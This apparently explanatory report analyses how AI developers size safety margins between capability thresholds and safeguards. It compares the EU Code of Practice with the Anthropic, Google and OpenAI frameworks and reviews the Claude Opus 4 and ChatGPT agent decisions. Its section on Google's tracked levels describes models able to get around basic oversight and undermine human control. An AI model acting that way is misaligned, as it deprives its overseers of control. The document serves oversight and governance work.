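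Bostrom (2026) argues against delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People alive today will die without better medicine, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. For them, he argues, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he advises readers not to fixate on the paper's numbers, and he leaves out the case for minimising existential risk regardless of who is alive now. His argument is also about when to build superintelligence, so it applies only weakly to a margin that delays one model by seven months.

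A different approach is to base the risk limit on what is achievable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, which it calls enormously high compared with aviation. AI Futures Project based the figure on how far it thought the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of China, not on what people would consider acceptable.

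In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models such a cap using the AI Futures Project's judgments. In one policy, a company first devotes all its compute to safety research and then resumes development. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years. Gan reports risk and lost services separately. A developer could do the same for its own choice, so that people who value the two differently can still use the result.

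Gan's model also shows that delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to improve safeguards. If safety research is unproductive, a strict limit on risk can require years of delay.

Structural engineers never found a purely objective way to choose an acceptable probability either. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* describes the target probabilities for high-consequence events as somewhat arbitrary and based on judgment. A developer can still open its judgment to criticism by publishing the probability it accepts, and its reasons, before it sees the forecast.

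### Errors with a common cause

The three errors in the example were independent, but a team that is bad at elicitation will probably get all three estimates wrong in the harmful direction. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 in that direction, the combined spread rises from 0.32 to 0.45. A margin of 5.6x is then too small 4.9% of the time, and reducing that to 1% requires a margin of 11x.

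Using separate teams doesn't make their errors independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. A later study of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems found the same pattern. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A developer that uses one of its own models to attack a safeguard that another of its models helped build should expect the two models to miss some of the same flaws.

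Common causes also matter when a developer raises its safeguard limit by adding more protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the ideal case, in which ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, so all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that disables all ten, the chance of total failure rises to 1%, the same as for a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

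### Thick tails

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, and forecasts of AI may not be so well behaved. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard alternative with thicker tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. With the same overall spread, it gives these factors:

| Accepted chance | Normal distribution | Thick-tailed distribution |
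|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 77 |

No developer has enough past forecasts to tell which of the two curves is right. The choice hardly matters at 1%, but at 0.1% it determines whether the developer can train anything. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, a debate paper on building codes, describes a related problem in which two equally justifiable sets of probability assumptions can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. The paper recommends that engineers agree on one standard set, which would at least make their results comparable.

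### A mistake in the calculation itself

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the developer's calculation has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and that if it is, the model has a 20% chance of outgrowing the safeguard. Increasing the factor from 5.6 to 9.8 then cuts the calculated risk from 1% to 0.1%, but the real risk only from about 2% to about 1.1%.

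A 5% chance of a serious mistake is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite evidence that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though many were minor. They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the problem, so a developer could ask an outside group to estimate the risk by a different method.

Many of the inputs are also little more than guesses. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm as the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success. AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. For cybercrime, they start with an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their values for attack volumes,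 success rates and the effect of release conditions as their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

### When a fixed factor is better

A precise probability gives a false impression of knowledge if the developer can't defend the inputs behind it. Anyone who wants a larger run can also adjust those inputs by arguing that the forecast and the safeguard limit are more certain than they look. Halving both spreads almost doubles the permitted run, from 2.7 to 5.0 times, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a spread of 0.10 was wrong and 0.20 right.

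A fixed factor leaves less room for this and also gives some protection against the errors in analysis that worried Hansson. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests a margin of this kind, a threshold halfway to expert ability, which needs no probabilities.

The opposing view is that rough probabilities are unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often must use imprecise and contested estimates when doing nothing is also a choice. JCSS likewise treats the probabilities in its code as degrees of belief for making decisions, not necessarily as observable frequencies. A developer that picks a factor of 10 is also making a judgment about probability, even if it never states one.

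Both sides are partly right. A developer can use rough probabilities to test how a fixed factor would perform if its assumptions were wrong, then adopt the factor as a rule and keep it even when someone proposes better inputs. The table shows this test for factors of 5.6 and 10, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of failure at 5.6 | Chance of failure at 10 |
|---|---|---|
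| Original example | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Thick tails | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Correlated errors | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Safeguard limit has a spread of 0.40 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 5% chance of a tenfold jump | 4.9% | 2.6% |

A factor of 10 keeps the chance of failure below 3% in every row, and that claim is easier to defend than a claim of exactly 1%. But if the limit has a spread of 0.40 and there is also a 5% chance of a jump, a factor of 10 fails about 4% of the time.

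It also allows a run of only 1.5 times the current model, which may not be worth the cost of training. With the factor fixed, the developer can get a larger run only by improving the safeguard, not by arguing about probabilities. Each doubling of the safeguard limit doubles the largest run allowed.

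## Check the margin against company policies and the EU code

A developer that has chosen a margin, such as a factor of 10, may also have to show that the margin satisfies rules the developer has signed or published. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin but leaves its size to the developer, and the policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't give a size either. A reviewer can still check what the margin allows for, how soon the developer has to measure again, and who can change the rules.

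### What the EU code requires a margin to cover

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, though keeping the commitments is not conclusive evidence of compliance. One of its three chapters contains the safety commitments. According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

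The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

Measure 4.1 of the code contains the margin. The developer first defines measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. These tiers are capability thresholds under another name. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that suits the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

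- The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of poor elicitation. The accuracy of similar assessments in the past is relevant here.
- The safeguards may be weaker than expected, because people get round them or switch them off.

These correspond closely to the three errors in the worked example: later gains, a wrong forecast (before training, the developer's assessment is a forecast) and a wrong safeguard limit. The example also shows why a margin should cover all three. If the developer allowed only for a wrong forecast and accepted a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, it would calculate a factor of 2.9 and approve a run of about 10 times the current model. With the other two errors included, that run has a 29% chance of exceeding the limit. Covering all three errors takes a total factor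 of about 11 (2 for expected later gains multiplied by 5.6 for uncertainty), which cuts the largest run to 2.7 times the current model.

The *Code of Practice* requires the developer to justify its method but does not specify whether 2.9 or 11 is right, so a reviewer should ask for the size of each allowance and the evidence behind it. The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because it gives the reviewer grounds to ask for the developer's old forecasts and their errors.

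Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions. If the next tier lies at 9 times the current model's effective compute, METR's estimates of the speed of progress imply that the developer would reach it in about four to nine months, with a central estimate of six. A developer that needs nine months to build the safeguards for that tier would know that they will probably be three months late.

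Outsiders may never see these dates, because developers send their frameworks to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the code, gives no dates for reaching the next tier.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires less on this point. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves and are not required to set a margin.

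### From a sixfold buffer to a strong argument

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that figure in October 2024, judging that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and the best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical.

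In place of both, the company had to make a case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds, a standard that remained in the May 2025 version. The policy gave no number for this distance, but a reviewer could work out a minimum from its rule on reassessment. Anthropic required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model within a factor of 4 of a threshold could cross it before the next assessment. If effective compute also grows by a factor of 1.2 during testing and the developer may have misjudged the distance by a factor of 2, the minimum rises to a factor of 9.6.

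The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a policy page updated on 2 December. The "sufficiently far" standard and the fourfold interval are no longer in the rules and appear only in the version's record of past changes. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about the remaining danger for each capability threshold. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For this threshold, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal the weights. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

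These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

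Anthropic lists its own plans separately. For the weapons threshold, it plans to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced to block dangerous requests and answers. This plan sets a minimum robustness for the filters but not the highest model capability for which that minimum is enough, so a reviewer would still need a value for R. If the models improve while the filters stay equally robust, Anthropic's margin will shrink even though it has kept to its plan.

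Only the threshold for automated AI research includes a number that resembles a measurement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed also counts. This gives useful warning, because a developer that waits to observe a doubling has already lost part of its margin. The policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it does not set any.

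### Warnings before a threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has a more explicit warning system. Google sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, which are the levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. An alert should go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer but doesn't give its size.

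The framework's glossary describes the alerts as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. Under the spacing rule, the buffer must exceed the growth between two assessments. If each new model has three times the effective compute of the last and Google assesses only new models, a buffer of less than 3x would be too small even with perfect tests. A reviewer should therefore ask Google to state the buffer in the same unit as the growth it expects.

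Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to use details of the setting it is running in. A model reaches this level when Google can't rule out that, without additional safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control.

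A tracked level can provide an early warning, since a model that could help with a smaller attack may later be able to help with a larger one. But Google defines tracked levels by the harm a model could do, not by their distance from a critical level. The two levels could therefore be close enough for a model to pass both between assessments. Version 3.1 has no tracked levels for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

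Google's framework lets the company wait until a model reaches a capability level before choosing specific safeguards, on the grounds that it can't always foresee what a model beyond today's frontier will require. Until Google chooses them, there is no safeguard limit to compare with the model's capability, so the warning has to come early enough for Google to design, build and test the safeguards.

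OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. High means a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means it creates a new kind of danger. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. These scores approximate the capability threshold, so they do not include a deliberate buffer like Google's. However, OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

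OpenAI gives forecasts a role at three points:

- If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI chooses an unfinished version to assess before release.
- If a system seems likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision.
- A model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical needs additional safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it.

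The framework does not specify how probable a crossing must be before it counts as a forecast. Take the earlier forecast of a 48% score with a 5% chance of exceeding 61%, and suppose that Critical corresponds to a score of 60%. The developer's best estimate is below Critical, but the chance of reaching 60% is about 6%, so the developer would have to plan for Critical if it must act on any chance of 5% or more. A reviewer should ask which probability the company used, because that choice could change the safeguards.

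OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and that the company would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. A reviewer therefore needs to ask OpenAI which version of its rules applied when it made each decision.

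### What OpenAI counts as a margin

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code and SB 53. In it, OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Its one example is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This practice makes the margin wider when the test is less precise. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold. If the test's standard error is 5 points, the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold unless it scores at least about 8 points below it. If the standard error is 10 points, the margin is about 16 points. A developer with imprecise tests therefore has to apply its safeguards earlier, which gives it a reason to improve the tests.

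But this margin covers only errors in the assessment, while Measure 4.1 also requires a margin to allow for capability gained later and safeguards that fail. OpenAI may allow for these elsewhere, since it treats test results as lower bounds and assesses its safeguards separately, but its framework doesn't explain how it combines those steps with the margin. When Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, it may consider capability gains after the assessment and the chance that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts the safeguards, but it doesn't commit to considering either.

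OpenAI's two frameworks also define the harm differently. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet its upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons are worded almost identically to the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds. A model below the High threshold could still contribute to an incident that kills 60 people. A reviewer should ask OpenAI why the lower level of harm did not lead to a lower capability threshold.

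The companies also measure a model's help to an attacker against different baselines. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a threshold from moving as public tools improve, but because the baselines differ, "significant help" in one policy is not directly comparable with the same phrase in another.

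### When the next test is due

Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice* requires lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. The developer chooses and justifies the triggers, which it can define by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access. The spacing rule applies directly to triggers based on training compute. For other triggers, the reviewer has to work out how much the model can improve between tests.

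Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it runs quicker checks at the end of post-training and repeats the full assessment if the model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier safety case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI gives two possible triggers for lighter tests: the release of an updated model and a reason to believe the risk has materially changed.

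When releases trigger testing, the gaps between tests can be long. Suppose a developer releases a major model every four months and progress runs at twice the ordinary rate. Effective compute then grows 4.3-fold between releases. If it grows another 1.2-fold during testing and the alert threshold is off by a factor of 2, the developer needs a buffer of about 10-fold. Tests before release also come late for the risks of theft and internal use, which can arise before the tests are run.

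OpenAI's second trigger depends on someone noticing a change. The company makes this easier by recording the foreseeable conditions under which each model's safety argument would no longer hold. A reviewer can ask OpenAI to turn those conditions into tests. For example, if an argument assumes that a model can't work alone for more than a day, the company could test that ability every month.

Anthropic now has deadlines for reports instead of a fixed interval for tests. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report could be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. Over seven months, effective compute grows 3.6-fold at the ordinary rate and 13-fold at twice that rate.

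Separate updates can shorten the gap. Anthropic promises one when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It doesn't quantify "significantly" in either case. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow assessment delays the update.

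Thresholds based on the speed of progress also involve a delay. The *Preparedness Framework* treats self-improvement as Critical if AI helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. If "several" means three and effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year, then at five times that speed it would grow about 16-fold while the company waited for confirmation. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator. An earlier indicator, an AI agent that is superhuman at research, is also enough to meet the threshold.

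### Who can move the line

Moving the threshold or the alert can eliminate a margin even if the model hasn't changed. Google allows itself to move an alert after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the alert went off too early, but it also lets the company relax its own warning when it has an incentive to ignore it.

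A reviewer can use the spacing rule to check such a change. Suppose a developer moves an alert from a sixth of the effective compute of the critical level to a third. The buffer halves from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3. If growth during testing and errors in placing the alert together take up a factor of 1.5, the longest safe interval between tests falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2. A developer that moves the alert but keeps the old interval has less protection, even if it was right that the first alert was too cautious.

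Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised the new one four times by 8 July. Three of the revisions changed a capability threshold or how the company applies it. In July, it decided that the threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. This is reasonable for estimating how long a margin will last, because that depends on the overall speed of progress, but Anthropic made the decision while its models were approaching the threshold.

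Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect and posts a marked-up comparison with the previous one. OpenAI publishes material changes to its framework for regulators within 30 days after making them, so an outsider could be checking a decision against outdated rules for up to a month.

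Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. If progress ran at twice its ordinary rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, so the condition for an early review matters more than the annual date.

Each company can also consider what its competitors have released. If another public model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, one more such model adds less risk. The safeguards that a company requires could then fall even though its own model is no safer. The conditions differ:

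- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after confirming rigorously that a competitor has released such a model. It has to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.
- Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.
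- Google lists other companies' models among the factors it considers, without a special approval or announcement.

A reviewer should therefore ask for two margins, one for the model's own risk and one after any allowance for competitors. If only the second is acceptable, the developer is relying on other companies' weak safeguards.

The table compares the rules. For Anthropic, it also includes the 2025 version, because the dispute about numbers centres on the change between the two versions.

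| Rules | Unit | Size of the margin | Trigger for retesting | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice* | Measurable risk tiers that the developer defines | "Appropriate", no number | Points the developer sets, such as time or compute | The developer changes its own framework and notifies the AI Office |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capability thresholds, with effective compute for the test interval | "Sufficiently far" | Fourfold effective compute or six months of later gains | The board |
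| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability thresholds, one of them partly a speed of progress | None, but a "strong argument" | No fixed test interval; risk reports every three to six months | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Google, April 2026 | Critical and tracked capability levels | A safety buffer, no number | First external release, then material gains in capability | Google, with review by its governance bodies |
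| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High and Critical thresholds | None stated | Deployments that could reach a threshold, or a forecast of severe risk in development | The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Risk tiers | "Appropriate safety margins", no number | An updated model or a suspected change in risk | OpenAI's legal team manages changes, with board oversight of material ones |

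A reviewer should use the version of each document that was in force when the run began and list any later changes separately. Otherwise a developer could bring a run back within its margin by editing the rules.

### The dispute over numbers

MIRI criticises such frameworks for implying a confidence that nobody has justified. Google's framework illustrates the problem. Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if an assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the levels. Yet the company also describes the science of risk assessment as still developing and its own assessments as partly subjective. If the tests miss one dangerous model in twenty, Google would deem that model's risk acceptable too.

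Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on the AI Lab Watch blog, faults the 2025 version for not discussing the details of its capability tests or specifying safeguards for Critical models. The framework instead called for halting further development of such models until OpenAI had specified those safeguards.

The loss is easier to see with Anthropic because its earlier numbers are on record. Under the old rules, an auditor with the training logs could check whether the company had tested a model after every fourfold increase. The auditor now has to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, eventually for all frontier developers.

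Anthropic's first defence is that a precise number can be worse than none if nobody knows enough to choose it. The company found that specific methods became outdated as research advanced and lists of required safeguards were too rigid. The sixfold buffer supports this defence, since Anthropic never published a calculation behind it. A developer that met the requirement might have felt safe with a buffer that was too small for its tests.

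The second defence, which GovAI shares, is that a modest commitment is better than one a company won't keep. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Other people may rely on such a promise when they decide how much outside regulation is necessary. If the company would abandon the promise once competitors pulled ahead, the people relying on it are better off knowing beforehand. Critics can answer that Anthropic removed the promise before anyone could find out whether the company would keep it.

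Both defences justify omitting some numbers better than others. A promise to stop at a particular level may be very expensive, and whether a developer can keep it depends on its competitors. A promise to test after every fourfold increase costs far less, and a developer can keep it whatever its competitors do, so competition does not justify dropping it. The worry about false precision is also a reason to publish a number with its range of error. A developer that gives its buffer as "between 3 and 12, most likely 6" claims no more knowledge than it has, and a reviewer can still see that the lower end is too small for fourfold testing.

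A developer can also leave the size of its margin out of its policy and put it in the report on each model. The report would give the estimated distance to the next threshold, the error in that estimate, the safeguard limit and the date of the next test. Anthropic already promises to keep its safeguards in line with what its risk reports describe, or to report noteworthy changes. Under the EU code, developers also have to send the AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. If the estimate is wrong, the company has not broken a promise, and it can use the error to help set the next margin.

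## Decide what to do when the margin is used up

Sooner or later, a forecast or test will show that a model is too close to the limit of its safeguard. The developer can then stop or shorten the training run, strengthen the safeguard, restrict who can use the model, or accept the extra risk and record the decision. It can also combine these responses.

### Four ways to respond

| Response | How fast it works | Main cost | What it leaves open |
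|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or shorten the run | Hours | Idle chips, and a later or weaker model | Theft of copies that already exist |
| Strengthen the safeguard | Days for a patch, months for a new system | Staff, computation and blocked harmless requests | Errors in the new limit |
| Restrict access | Hours | Lost customers and useful work | Theft, and misuse inside the company |
| Accept and record the risk | Immediately | Possible harm, mostly to other people | The whole danger |

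Stopping the run is the only response that keeps the capability from existing, so it also works against dangers nobody has thought of. Shortening the run sacrifices less. If a developer plans a run with ten times the last model's effective compute but stops it halfway, the new model has about five times the last model's effective compute. That doubles the safety factor and gives up nearly four months of ordinary progress.

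Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, allowed the company to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold, until stronger protections were ready. If a model in training became as capable as one that already needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause the run until that security was in place. The company also planned to warn staff that pauses might happen and to rehearse them.

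When there is time, strengthening the safeguard is the most attractive response because the developer can keep the model it planned. Small repairs can be quick. In 2025, for example, Anthropic aimed to reinforce its filters within days to weeks of discovering a new jailbreak. Improving security takes longer. Anthropic needed more than 100 separate controls for ASL-3, and its policy expected 5 to 10% of employees to work on security.

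A new safeguard also adds less room than it seems to, because nobody has tested it for long and its limit is less certain. In the worked example, a limit of 30 times allowed a run of 2.7 times at a 1% risk. Doubling the limit to 60 times would allow a run of 5.4 times if the spread of the limit stayed at 0.20. If the spread is 0.30 instead, the required safety factor rises from 5.6 to 8.1, and the largest run is only 3.7 times.

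Restricting access works quickly because the developer controls the accounts. If one user in 100,000 would try to build a weapon, a million users would include about ten such people, while a group of a thousand would have about a 1% chance of including at least one, even before vetting. The developer can also restrict only some uses. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could block certain answers or send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, and it exempted vetted organisations from some filters so that they could continue legitimate research. These restrictions don't prevent someone from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic could not secure the weights even with temporary measures, its last resort was to delete them.

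Accepting the risk can be reasonable when the shortfall is small compared with the measurement error, or when delay would also do harm. In the worked example, accepting a 5% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 1% saves about $280 million in delay but adds $400 million in expected harm, mostly to people outside the company. The record should therefore name the person who accepted the risk and give the estimate, the reasons and an expiry date, because an exception without an expiry date can easily become the new margin.

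### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

Often the developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated such a model as though it had, and OpenAI has done the same in practice. Under this rule, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, and a long, inconclusive investigation doesn't delay protections. Anthropic expected that it might not be able to rule out a threshold for a long time, even while its models were not demonstrably close to it.

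The rule is easiest to defend when protection is cheap. Suppose using a model above the threshold without a filter would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and an effective filter costs $50 million. The filter is worth activating if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 0.5%. If the only protection is a delay that costs $700 million, the delay is worth it only if that chance is above 7%. A developer that has already built its safeguards can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence than one that would have to stop training.

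Once a developer treats one threshold as crossed, it also has to show that the model is below the next. If those tests are inconclusive too, the rule requires the next level of protection, which may not exist. When Anthropic wrote its 2025 policy, it had not yet specified its ASL-4 safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare the ASL-3 measures after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was far enough below the threshold for biological and similar weapons not to need the measures, but it had improved on some related tasks, and the company expected a later model to come close to the threshold. Because Anthropic acted on this forecast, it had the measures ready when tests of Claude Opus 4 proved inconclusive.

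In the most direct of these tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that people with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio between these scores, which was 2.53. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

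The result was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached it. The statistics support that judgment. Each average had an error of plus or minus 13 points. If that figure is the spread between participants and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the error of the average, the range is wider.

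Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each. Anthropic treated a score above 80% as a sign of the dangerous ability and one below 50% as ruling it out. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Everyone in the planning trial also made critical errors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is much weaker evidence than real laboratory work.

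The rule left room for judgment. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, so neither score ruled the ability out. Anthropic still released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Its uplift was only 1.70, and outside experts found it clearly less capable than Opus 4. A developer that decides which tests count only after seeing the results can make the rule as strict or lenient as it likes.

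Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The company kept testing Opus 4 after release, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the stronger protections proved unnecessary.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and use other services on a user's behalf. OpenAI rated it High for biology and chemistry in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for a High rating.

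Its main argument was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, so several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold.

The test results were mixed. On questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

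Seven biosecurity experts also tried the model for three to five hours each. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes for some users, but that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months. In some of SecureBio's tests, the model apparently began to answer after a single short step of reasoning, and it scored below o3, so those scores may understate what it could do.

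Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical blog post, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its framework requires for a High model, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. A precautionary rating protects people only if the company implements all the safeguards that go with it. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

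### Acting on a forecast

In both 2025 cases, the company had a finished model to test. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

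Anthropic used a forecast because much of its evidence on acceleration arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. In the first version of the filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

A forecast gives the developer time to prepare, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Outsiders may not see the reasoning either. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on acceleration and said the company's redactions kept it from sharing some of the material, including forecasts for future models. In the filing, Anthropic didn't name the models behind its forecast or say how much acceleration it expected, or when.

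Forecasts are also harder to prove wrong. If a company slows down because it expects an acceleration, the acceleration may never come, and critics will call the warning a false alarm. So the company should record what it expects to happen if it does nothing, with dates and probabilities.

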